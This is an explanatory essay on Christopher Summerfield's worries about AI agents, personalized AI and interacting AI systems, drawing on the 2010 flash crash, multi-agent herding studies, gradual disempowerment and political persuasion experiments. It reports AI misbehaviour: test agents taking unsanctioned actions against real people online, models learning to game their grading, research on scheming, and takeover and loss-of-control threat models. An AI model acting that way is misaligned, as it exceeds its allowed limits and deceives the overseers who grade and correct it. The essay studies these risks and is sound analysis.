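# Christopher Summerfield on the risks of AI agents, personalized AI and interacting AI systems

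## Who Summerfield is and where he stands among the camps on AI risk

Christopher Summerfield is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at the University of Oxford who studies how artificial intelligence may harm people and societies. He writes mostly about large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to converse and carry out tasks. The people who argue about the dangers of these systems fall into rival camps, which disagree about how capable AI is and what it might do. Summerfield shares concerns with two of the camps but belongs to neither. His own worries are AI that acts for its user, AI tailored to each user, and the unplanned effects of many AI systems interacting.

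Summerfield trained in psychology and neuroscience in London, New York and Paris, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield*, and his Oxford laboratory uses computer simulations, behavioural tests and brain imaging to study how people make decisions. He also spent years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, where he looked for ways that AI could help people who disagree. One study he led there, which he mentions in Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* (2025), tested an AI political mediator that read the participants' opinions and drafted statements the whole group might endorse. In January 2024, Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced that he was joining the body the British government had set up to test new AI systems, since renamed the AI Security Institute.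 He was still its research director in April 2026, when the host of unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026) introduced him by that title.

Summerfield finished the main text of *These Strange New Minds* at the end of 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and added an afterword before Viking published the book in March 2025. According to Reason's review, *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think*, he wrote in the afterword that LLMs had become better at reasoning and conversation over the previous two years, had begun to carry out tasks, and had become more useful to criminals. In a passage that a reader copied onto the book's Goodreads page, probably from the same afterword, he mentions a suspicion that AI was "hitting a wall". He wrote there that people were still waiting for an AI system to do something truly remarkable, a discovery that was obviously more than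 a clever reassembly of its training data. AI systems have since done this, so his remarks on the limits of LLMs are out of date, but his worries about their use have held up better.

### The three worries

Summerfield's first worry is the move from AI systems that supply information to AI agents, which take actions for their users. An agent could buy a flight that a chatbot would only recommend. When he spoke to Publishers Weekly in November 2024, the AI company Anthropic had just released a model that could take over a person's mouse and keyboard to finish a task, and he expected more like it.

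His second worry is personalization, the fitting of a model's answers or behavior to one user's beliefs, preferences or traits. In the podcast interview *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (Metacast, 2025), he said that anyone attached to their own opinions will like the idea of a machine that respects those opinions, until they think of all the people whose beliefs they would not want a machine to reinforce. He calls material that feeds people the views they already hold "autopropaganda." He also expects personalized systems to make some users emotionally dependent on them.

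Summerfield calls an agent personalized to its user "personal AI", a term he takes from the companies that want to sell it. Such an agent acts on one person's wishes as it understands them, so that person can hand over a good deal of ordinary life to it. Summerfield describes personal AI as a medium through which people would deal with the world. It would fetch information and resources for them, act on their behalf and shield them from other people's demands. He does not find this far-fetched, since technology already stands between people and most of what they do. In his view, the difference is that personal AI will pursue objectives, whereas today's technology mostly follows fixed rules.

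His third worry follows from everyone having an AI agent. If my agent books a table and yours manages the restaurant's bookings, they deal with each other, and a second economy of machines develops alongside the human one. Many interacting systems can produce feedback loops that nobody designed, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010, when share prices fell and recovered very quickly.

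In the same interview, published in June 2025, Summerfield said with some pride that he still had the same three worries as when he finished the book. He doesn't list them in order of concern. He told Publishers Weekly that over the long term he was most concerned about models interacting, and he repeated this to Nautilus seven months later. Most forecasts in the field from 2023 now look quaint, so his list deserves some credit for holding up for eighteen months. Experiments still have to settle whether the harms are as large as he fears.

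### Three communities

The last part of the book, "Are we all doomed?", opens with a chapter called "Mêlée à trois" (a three-way brawl). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the three sides in her review for the TLS (2025).

One community fears existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its members worry that a system far more intelligent than people, when told to fix global warming, would destroy humanity as part of the solution. They also worry that a system able to improve itself would come to protect itself, and would gather power and resources to do so. Effective accelerationists, who oppose them, believe that AI's benefits will be so great that society should speed up its development and keep regulators from slowing it down.

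The remaining community holds that AI progress is overhyped and that people should deal with the harms AI already causes before turning to speculative ones. According to Mitchell, the book calls them "#AIhypers", which is easy to misread because they complain about hype rather than produce it. Summerfield's interviewer on the Metacast recording spoke instead of hypers, anti-hypers and safety hypers, but "critics of hype" is clearer than any of these labels.

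Critics of AI hype and people who fear existential risk tend to be at odds, though outsiders often take them for allies because both warn against AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's admission that he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing until he took a job in the field and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Who sides with whom also depends on the question. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* gives the example of the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI threatens human existence. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Their opponents, the AI enthusiast Yann LeCun and Mitchell herself, a critic of hype, agreed on little except that the threat of extinction was overblown.

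Some critics of AI hype say they take long-term risks seriously. Among them are Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for public control of automated systems. They argue that extreme positions about superintelligence rest on weak analysis and get in the way of governing AI well.

### Present harms, and whether LLMs think

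Much of what Summerfield says about harm could come from AlgorithmWatch. When Publishers Weekly asked what troubled him most about AI, he began with two harms already happening: intimate image abuse, including sexual images of children and faked pornography of adults, and financial fraud using synthetic voices and video. He gave Nautilus a longer list of old problems that AI was likely to make worse. Automation would disrupt work, capital would concentrate in a few multinational companies, false information would spread, criminals would attack critical infrastructure, and data centers would consume energy, water and rare minerals. In *The Machine Who Knew Too Much*, her review of the book for the Literary Review, Joanna Kavenna was relieved to find an author who was neither utopian nor "a doleful Cassandra".

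Summerfield disagrees with many critics of AI hype about what LLMs can do. These critics often argue that an LLM only predicts words and so cannot think or understand. Summerfield used to believe something close to this. He thought that a system would need senses to learn about the world, and that nobody could know what a cat was from reading about cats, but he now says he was wrong. He calls himself broadly a functionalist, someone who classes a mental process by what it does rather than what it is made of. This view underlies his Duck Test, under which we should assume that something is a duck if it swims and quacks like one. In a line that the Reason reviewer highlights, he writes that denying that LLMs think at all takes "a new and rather convoluted definition of what it means to 'think'".

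Summerfield adds an argument from neuroscience. Researchers can record how the brains of monkeys and people represent meanings and compare the patterns with those inside artificial neural networks. He said on Metacast that the patterns are strikingly alike, and that the simplest explanation is that brains and networks share some principles of computation.

In the book, Summerfield sorts the disputants into "equivalentists", who see no reason in principle why a machine could not think, and "exceptionalists", who hold that human or biological minds have something that machines must lack. Mitchell objects in the TLS that this conflates the question of whether any machine could ever think or want something, which philosophers have argued over for centuries, with the question of whether today's LLMs do. She says Summerfield unfairly counts people as exceptionalists if they answer no to the second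 question, even when they expect some later machine to think. She thinks his own account of how LLMs differ from people counts against him, because it describes systems that arguably have no sense of self, motives, feelings or memory of their own experiences. She also brings up Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that many users were sure understood them deeply, though it only turned their remarks back on them with stock phrases.

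Her other point is the practical one that people who take an LLM for a mind may expect things of it, such as romance, that they would never expect of a library. The law may also come to treat LLMs as minds, which would matter for copyright, because a mind that reads a book and thinks about it doesn't infringe copyright, whereas a library that hosts pirated copies does.

When Mitchell's review came up in the June 2025 interview, Summerfield did not respond to it directly but spoke about exceptionalists in general. He said that current models reason about mathematics and logic better than most educated people, and that those who still refuse to call this "reasoning" do so out of a "radical humanism", a wish to reserve certain concepts for humans. He called this position both defensible and ideological. He also admitted that his two camps were a cartoon of the ends of a spectrum, which concedes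 part of Mitchell's complaint.

The answer works against someone who says that LLMs reason badly, and it has become stronger since he gave it. It does not address Mitchell's distinction, because a system might reason very well and still lack most of what people mean by a mind. But Summerfield and Mitchell are closer on this point than they sound. Summerfield says in the same interview that describing a system as reasoning implies nothing about its motives, its moral standing or the relationships people should have with it. He told Nautilus that AI is best thought of as a tool, and that people who talk to it should remember that they are using a technology company's service. A judge who took that view could accept that an LLM reasons and still ask whether the company had the right to copy the books. The Washington Post's reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, complained more broadly that *These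 Strange New Minds* "glosses over some of the key arguments from AI critics", which seems fair given the exceptionalist label.

Summerfield's three worries depend little on whether AI systems have minds. No one thinks a trading program has a mind, yet trading programs helped to crash a market. He said in the June interview that people should fear the side effects of linking together many systems that may each be weak.

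### Takeover and the loss of control

Summerfield does not believe that LLMs will destroy humanity, and he has said that he worries less about the runaway abilities of a single agent than about the behavior of many. One of his reasons is that people are not very clever alone. He likes to say that if a person and a chimpanzee were left on a desert island, he would bet on the chimpanzee. Humans grew powerful by cooperating, so he finds it strange to fear a lone machine that is like a person but far better.

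He has also questioned the evidence that existing models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They warned that scheming research risked repeating the faults of the ape studies, which had relied on anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They called for better experiments, so the paper gives no grounds for assuming that models do not scheme.

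The case for existential risk does not depend on such experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they start from the premise that the leading companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything. Developers train such a system by rewarding good behavior rather than writing its goals. The reviewer at Lawfare explains that a system can behave helpfully throughout its training and still have acquired odd goals that lead to dangerous acts once its surroundings change. So by default "we lose control of it", as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would do about as well in a conflict with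 such a system as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would against a modern army.

The chimpanzee on the island is a poor reply to this because a superhuman system need not be alone. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies can work together. A better reply would challenge the claim that training leaves a system's goals to chance, but that worry has spread well beyond Yudkowsky and Soares. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported the fear that training rewards models for high scores and not for really helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, but Christiano knows the training method well,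 and the fault he describes is in how developers train models now.

Summerfield made his remarks about runaway agents in 2024 and 2025. He did not revise them on the unSILOed Podcast in April 2026, where he discussed language, brains and learning, so the earlier remarks shouldn't be read as a reply to Christiano.

On control, Summerfield is closer to the existential-risk camp than those remarks suggest. He told Nautilus that the technology has not yet outrun people's ability to control it, "but this is the direction of travel". The notes to a November 2025 episode of The Nick Standlea Show, *Ex–Google DeepMind Scientist, "The Real AI Threat is Losing Control", Christopher Summerfield* (2025), give his view of the real risk as "losing control, not extinction", though the field's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of control. He differs from that camp over how control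 would be lost. He has long expected gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to run on AI. He thinks this could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted, because agents will be too numerous and too fast for courts, markets and offices to cope with.

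## AI agents acting and interacting: the flash crash of 2010 as a model

Summerfield uses financial markets to explain what could go wrong among AI agents. He told Publishers Weekly that letting models interact was "likely to create instabilities", like the volatility that algorithmic trading brings to share prices. His main example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which illustrates systemic risk, a danger that arises from how the parts of a system interact, even if each part works as intended.

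### The crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already falling that day on bad news about European government debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon's events in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes. Offers to buy E-Mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

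At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier, similar sale, when people placed some of the orders by hand, the group took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it completed the whole sale in about twenty minutes.

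The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. They held about 3,300 contracts when they began to sell at 2:41, and they sold about 2,000 in the next few minutes. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program, which set its pace by volume alone, sold faster. Other firms were buying cheap E-Mini contracts and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The E-Mini lost 3% in four minutes.

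By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, with a net gain of only about 200. Trading volume was very high, but offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1% in 13 minutes and a rise of 6.4% in the next 23. The fund's program had sold fewer than half of its contracts by the time the price reached its lowest point, and it went on selling until about 2:51 while the price climbed. So the size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself,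 and it also mattered whether anyone was there to buy.

Some individual shares fared much worse than the index. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move, and a significant number of these firms then withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers to buy at a penny, and some buyers paid $100,000 for a share. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

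Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The traders' programs worsened it by buying the last contracts on offer at each price just before the price moved. The programs did the same on calm days, when it did little harm.

A made-up example, neither Summerfield's nor the regulators', shows why some falls die out and others keep growing. Suppose prices fall by 1%, programs respond by selling, and each round of selling causes a fall k times as large as the one before. After n falls, the total is (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k) percent. If k is 0.8, the falls shrink and the total never exceeds 5%. If k is 1.1, each fall is bigger than the last, and the total passes 15% after ten falls and keeps growing.

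In a real market, k depends on how much the programs sell after a given fall and how far each sale moves the price. On May 6, each sale moved the price further as buyers left, so programs that were harmless in the morning had become dangerous by 2:45. A pause gives buyers time to return, which brings k back below 1.

### From trading programs to a society of agents

In his Metacast interview, Summerfield described the second economy that he expects agents to form as "almost like a culture". Like any complex system, it could have feedback loops. Human societies have them too, but people have evolved norms that usually keep these loops in check, so they mostly live in reasonable peace, though "sometimes we go to war". AI agents are not guaranteed to have such norms, and he does not think anyone knows what else would hold back a runaway process among them. He therefore fears that many weak systems,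 once linked, could escape human control.

This society of agents does not exist yet, though some of its parts do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to read a file, send an email or move money. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read or analyze, grew from 27% to 65% of use. But 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work, and downloads don't show whether an agent ever used the tool. Stein describes the dangers of many agents acting at once as "mostly theoretical".

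Payments are the exception to watch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of Stein's study, counts 46 packages of tools able to make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency payments, which may be impossible to reverse.

According to the institute's own report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, agents being tested there in July 2026 also took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet, but the actions failed and caused no known harm.

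### Do AI agents have norms?

Summerfield's claim about norms is the most doubtful part of his argument. His remark that there is "no reason why they should have them" goes too far, because LLMs learn from text in which people follow norms, break them and argue about them. It would be odd if they picked up none. In June 2025 he told Nautilus that researchers had not yet extensively tested what happens when LLMs interact. A few experiments existed by then, and larger ones have followed.

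In one of the best-known experiments, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random within a group of 24 copies of a model. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. Every group still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, as did groups of 200. The experimenters tested four models: three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude.

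So agents can develop conventions without anyone planning them. These conventions were biased, however. When the list had only two letters, groups of agents with no initial preference still came to favor one letter over the other. The bias came from how the agents reacted to their early successes and failures, so a test of one agent's first choice would have missed it.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave a different letter from the one the group had settled on. In earlier experiments with people, about a quarter of a group had to do this to overturn a convention. Among the LLMs, the share needed ranged from 67% down to 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, and a convention that easy to overturn would do little to keep a society stable.

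Agreeing on a letter is also very different from sharing a norm against, say, filing a false claim. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that social norms depend on shared expectations, and that researchers have been too quick to treat matching behavior in experiments as proof of a norm. Critics of Ashery's experiment also suggested that the agents may only be repeating what was in their training data, and the experimenters responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). If the critics were right, that would weaken the claim that conventions emerge afresh among agents, but it would hardly help Summerfield, since it would mean that models do pick up human habits of coordination from text.

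More specifically, his argument depends on whether groups of agents correct their own mistakes, as groups of people often do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, 168,480 agents built on 13 models read song titles, picked four songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, which measured each song's own appeal. The others were in separate "worlds" of 720 agents and saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their world.

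The agents followed the crowd more than people had. Their recommendations strayed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people's downloads had when the songs appeared in random order beside their counts, and four times as far when the most popular songs came first. People had also recovered from bad starts, with later choices matching the songs' own appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The agents' later choices were sometimes a better match and sometimes a worse one, and the average change was close to zero when the popular songs came first.

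This supports Summerfield's fear, though the comparison is rough. The people listened to music, while the agents only read lyrics. Every world also held copies of a single model, whereas a real society of agents would be mixed. More capable models followed the crowd less. When the popular songs came first, GPT-5 strayed hardly further than people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, strayed more than eight times as far. Newer models may well follow the crowd even less, but Hashemi and colleagues found that this did not ensure that a group corrected itself.

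Better models bring a different problem, because they tend to make similar decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading situations. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more similar the remaining parts of their trades were, whether or not the same company had made both models.

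Correlated errors limit how much averaging can help. If N agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, then the variance of their average error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. For the models in the experiment, the first term was about half the variance of a single model, so averaging even a very large number of them would remove only about half the error variance.

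Whether that does harm depends on the information the agents receive. In a simulated market with sound information, LLM traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all the LLMs read the same eight comments wrongly claiming that the share was overvalued by 25–30%, they made the same reasonable mistake, and the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

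### Pauses and outside buyers

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned of the same danger in June 2026, saying that agents might all respond in the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank had already said it would test whether herding by agents could deepen a sell-off, Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April.

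A simulation suggests that LLM trading agents could deepen a crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a large sale that by itself drove the price down by 9.2%, close to the roughly 9% fall they give for 2010. They then added 400 LLM agents, each holding 300 shares and making a decision every four minutes. When the agents used a model that tended to sell as prices fell, the drop grew to 17.3%. Another model never traded on price movements alone, so agents built on it could not have deepened the fall in this way. The choice of model therefore changes k in the earlier example.

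Markets now have more safeguards than in 2010, when only the E-Mini had a pause that worked. But in another set of Wang and Saxena's runs, where a false news report set off the selling, the trading pause that American exchanges now use never started. Two other controls prevented both kinds of damage. One froze new orders after a sudden fall without waiting for the LLM to decide, and the other stopped any agent whose losses passed a fixed limit.

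Giving each agent its own emergency stop may not be enough. In 2010 the exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone at once, but when individual firms paused separately, they removed buyers when the market most needed them. Wang and Saxena's limits worked in a market where other traders were always ready to buy a share below its true value. If agents had also been doing that buying, stopping them might have deepened the fall.

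Safeguards are weaker outside finance. No single exchange can halt all the agents that book, buy, file and send messages for their users. The nearest equivalent is a company that runs a widely used model and could suspend it, but people can run models with downloadable weights on their own machines. Most activities also lack a price from which everyone can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. After the flash crash, the exchanges could cancel absurd trades the same day, but a message has already had its effect once someone has read it.

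The outside buyers of 2010 were people and firms with their own view of what a share was worth, and they returned once they had time to check their data. In a society of agents, their role would fall to people who notice a bad result and refuse to accept it, which they can do only if they are still watching. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Breeden thinks it unrealistic to have a person check everything an agent does, and she says that existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind.

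### When everything becomes easy

Summerfield also describes a risk that does not depend on feedback loops or misbehaving agents. Many institutions cope with demand only because using them takes effort. His example in the Metacast interview is "lawfare", the use of spurious legal claims as a weapon. In some jurisdictions, baseless claims are already profitable because the victim will settle rather than pay for a defense. Most people don't bring them because they lack legal training, don't know what grounds they could use and would have to do a lot of paperwork. An agent could find the grounds and do the paperwork after a few sentences of instruction.

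In an invented example, a baseless claim with a one in twenty chance of a $10,000 settlement is worth $500 on average. Nobody would put $2,000 worth of work into it, but plenty of people might file it if an agent could do so for $20.

Summerfield says that this problem would remain even if AI systems were perfectly aligned. That is true if "aligned" means faithful to the user. An agent that also took other people's interests into account would refuse to file baseless claims, but it would still file sound ones, and courts would struggle to handle so many. The increase would do some good, because the effort of going to court also keeps out people with good cases and no money. Defendants would have agents too, and might stop settling once a defense became cheap, which would leave too few judges to hear the cases.

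Stein gives other examples, such as agents swamping government websites and emergency phone lines, or withdrawing so much money at once that they start a bank run. These examples are still hypothetical, but effort no longer limits how many tools are built for agents. The share of new tool packages written with visible help from AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

### Corporations and gradual disempowerment

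A flash crash lasts minutes, but Summerfield also expects a slower loss of control, and he thinks people have already seen something like it in large corporations. A corporation can be more powerful than anyone in it. It follows its own rules and incentives, and perhaps no single person could stop it. But it moves only as fast as people can work by email or Slack. He expects systems of AI agents to behave similarly "at warp speed".

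In the same interview he named *Gradual Disempowerment* as his favorite recent paper on the subject. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in it that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run. People steer these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because firms need workers who can earn a living and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

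If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, so even managers who dislike the change have to accept it. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to keep its citizens content. These changes also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence the laws that might have restrained them. The outcomes range from people remaining comfortable but no longer deciding what the economy is for, to people being unable to afford land, energy or food.

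Summerfield summarizes this danger by saying that interactions between AI systems will "write us out of the equation", which is a different emphasis from that of Kulveit and colleagues. They do describe feedback between the economy, culture and the state, but their main cause is that institutions stop needing people, which could happen even if AI agents never dealt with each other. The corporation comparison fits their version better, because employees can strike, resign or report a crime, and a company that has replaced them with AI no longer faces those risks.

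*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress since the paper appeared gives little reason to doubt this. It is less certain that governments would let people's incomes collapse, since voters would notice long before they lost the power to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would by then be using their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

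## Personalized AI: the experiments on political persuasion

Summerfield's worry about personalization starts from a choice he described in his Metacast interview. AI developers can train a model to follow something like a shared sense of what is right, or they can fit it to each user's own. He told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that models tailored to individual beliefs were inevitable, because all the major developers were racing to build personalized assistants.

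A shared standard is hard to agree on. Summerfield asked in the same interview whether AI should represent potentially harmful views about immigrants if many people hold them. Other media faced that question and split into outlets for different political tastes. He saw the beginnings of such a split among AI models in Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to a "woke" ChatGPT. Personalization would take the split much further, until each user had a private outlet whose content nobody else saw. Summerfield's DeepMind mediator had the opposite purpose of finding common ground.

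Social media feeds already provide autopropaganda by showing people posts they agree with. Summerfield told Nautilus that a highly personalized AI system might also tell people only what they want to hear, and that the effect could be much stronger because it can "actively engage with you in persuasive dialogue". A feed can only select from existing posts, whereas an LLM can ask about a reader's doubts and write arguments that address them.

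Summerfield's argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI can use personal information to change people's minds, perhaps on behalf of a political campaign. The second is that AI that agrees with people hardens the views they already hold. Autopropaganda concerns the second claim, but the largest experiments, including his own, test the first.

### The "Levers" experiments

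*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Over three experiments, the models argued about 707 political issues, from health care to immigration. Summerfield was one of the paper's two senior authors.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with an LLM instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The experimenters compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for each person's initial rating.

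The average effect was 9.4 percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If the control group's average rating was 50, the other group's would be 59.4. That could happen if everyone moved about nine points, or if one person in five moved 47 points and the rest did not move.

Larger models were more persuasive. Among models that had received the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. But post-training, the later stages of training, could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5.

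The experimenters also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made two versions of Meta's Llama 2.3 points more persuasive, and the smaller one became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

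Prompts made a similar difference. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts did worse than that instruction alone, including two that asked the model to pay close attention to the listener. One told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing, and the other told it to appeal to their moral values.

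Personalization added 0.43 points on average, less than a twentieth of the typical effect, and no version added more than one point. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's first rating and written explanation. More elaborate versions combined these with nine other details, such as age, education and party, to train the persuading model or to choose among its replies.

This is strong evidence that giving a model information about each voter in advance does little to make a conversation more persuasive, which counts against the idea of AI "microtargeting". It is weaker evidence that tailoring in general has little effect, because even the models without that information could adapt to what participants wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added effect of having the information beforehand.

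The experiments lend more support to Summerfield's view of dialogue. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation, and the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation. However, a single message only roughly approximates a feed, which can show someone hundreds of posts over months.

About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The models were persuasive mostly because of the number of checkable claims they made, but making more of these claims reduced their accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

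False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the experimenters told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model trying to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones.

### The debate experiment and its correction

A smaller experiment seemed to show that AI is far more persuasive when it has personal details about the person it is debating. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.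 Before and after the debate, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the proposition being debated.

When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who lacked them. How many more people this represents depends on the starting share. If p is the share of people who end up above some point on the scale, the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose 30 people in 100 end up above the midpoint after debating a person. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44 people in 100, an increase of 14 percentage points. If only 5 people in 100 ended up above the midpoint after debating a person, the same change in odds would add fewer than four people.

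Salvi and colleagues also estimated the difference with a simpler analysis, which gave 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9% of its range. This is similar in size to the average effect in the "Levers" experiments, but it was measured against people who had debated another person, which tended to push them further towards the side they had been told to defend. The "Levers" control group heard no arguments.

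The 81.2% also combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the personal details. Isolating personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original paper called that difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. After the correction, the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They now say this comparison cannot establish an advantage for personalization, probably because each group was small.

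Before the correction, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) called the findings on personalization conflicting. These two experiments no longer conflict much, because an effect as small as the one in "Levers" falls within Salvi's wide range. Other kinds of personal information may still work better. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) raises the possibility that models need richer material, such as personality traits or moral outlook. The format may also matter. Salvi's GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and a model with so little room for facts may gain more from choosing the right one.

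### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which Summerfield also co-authored, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders.

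The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the experimenters limited them to about the length and speed of a debater's messages, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

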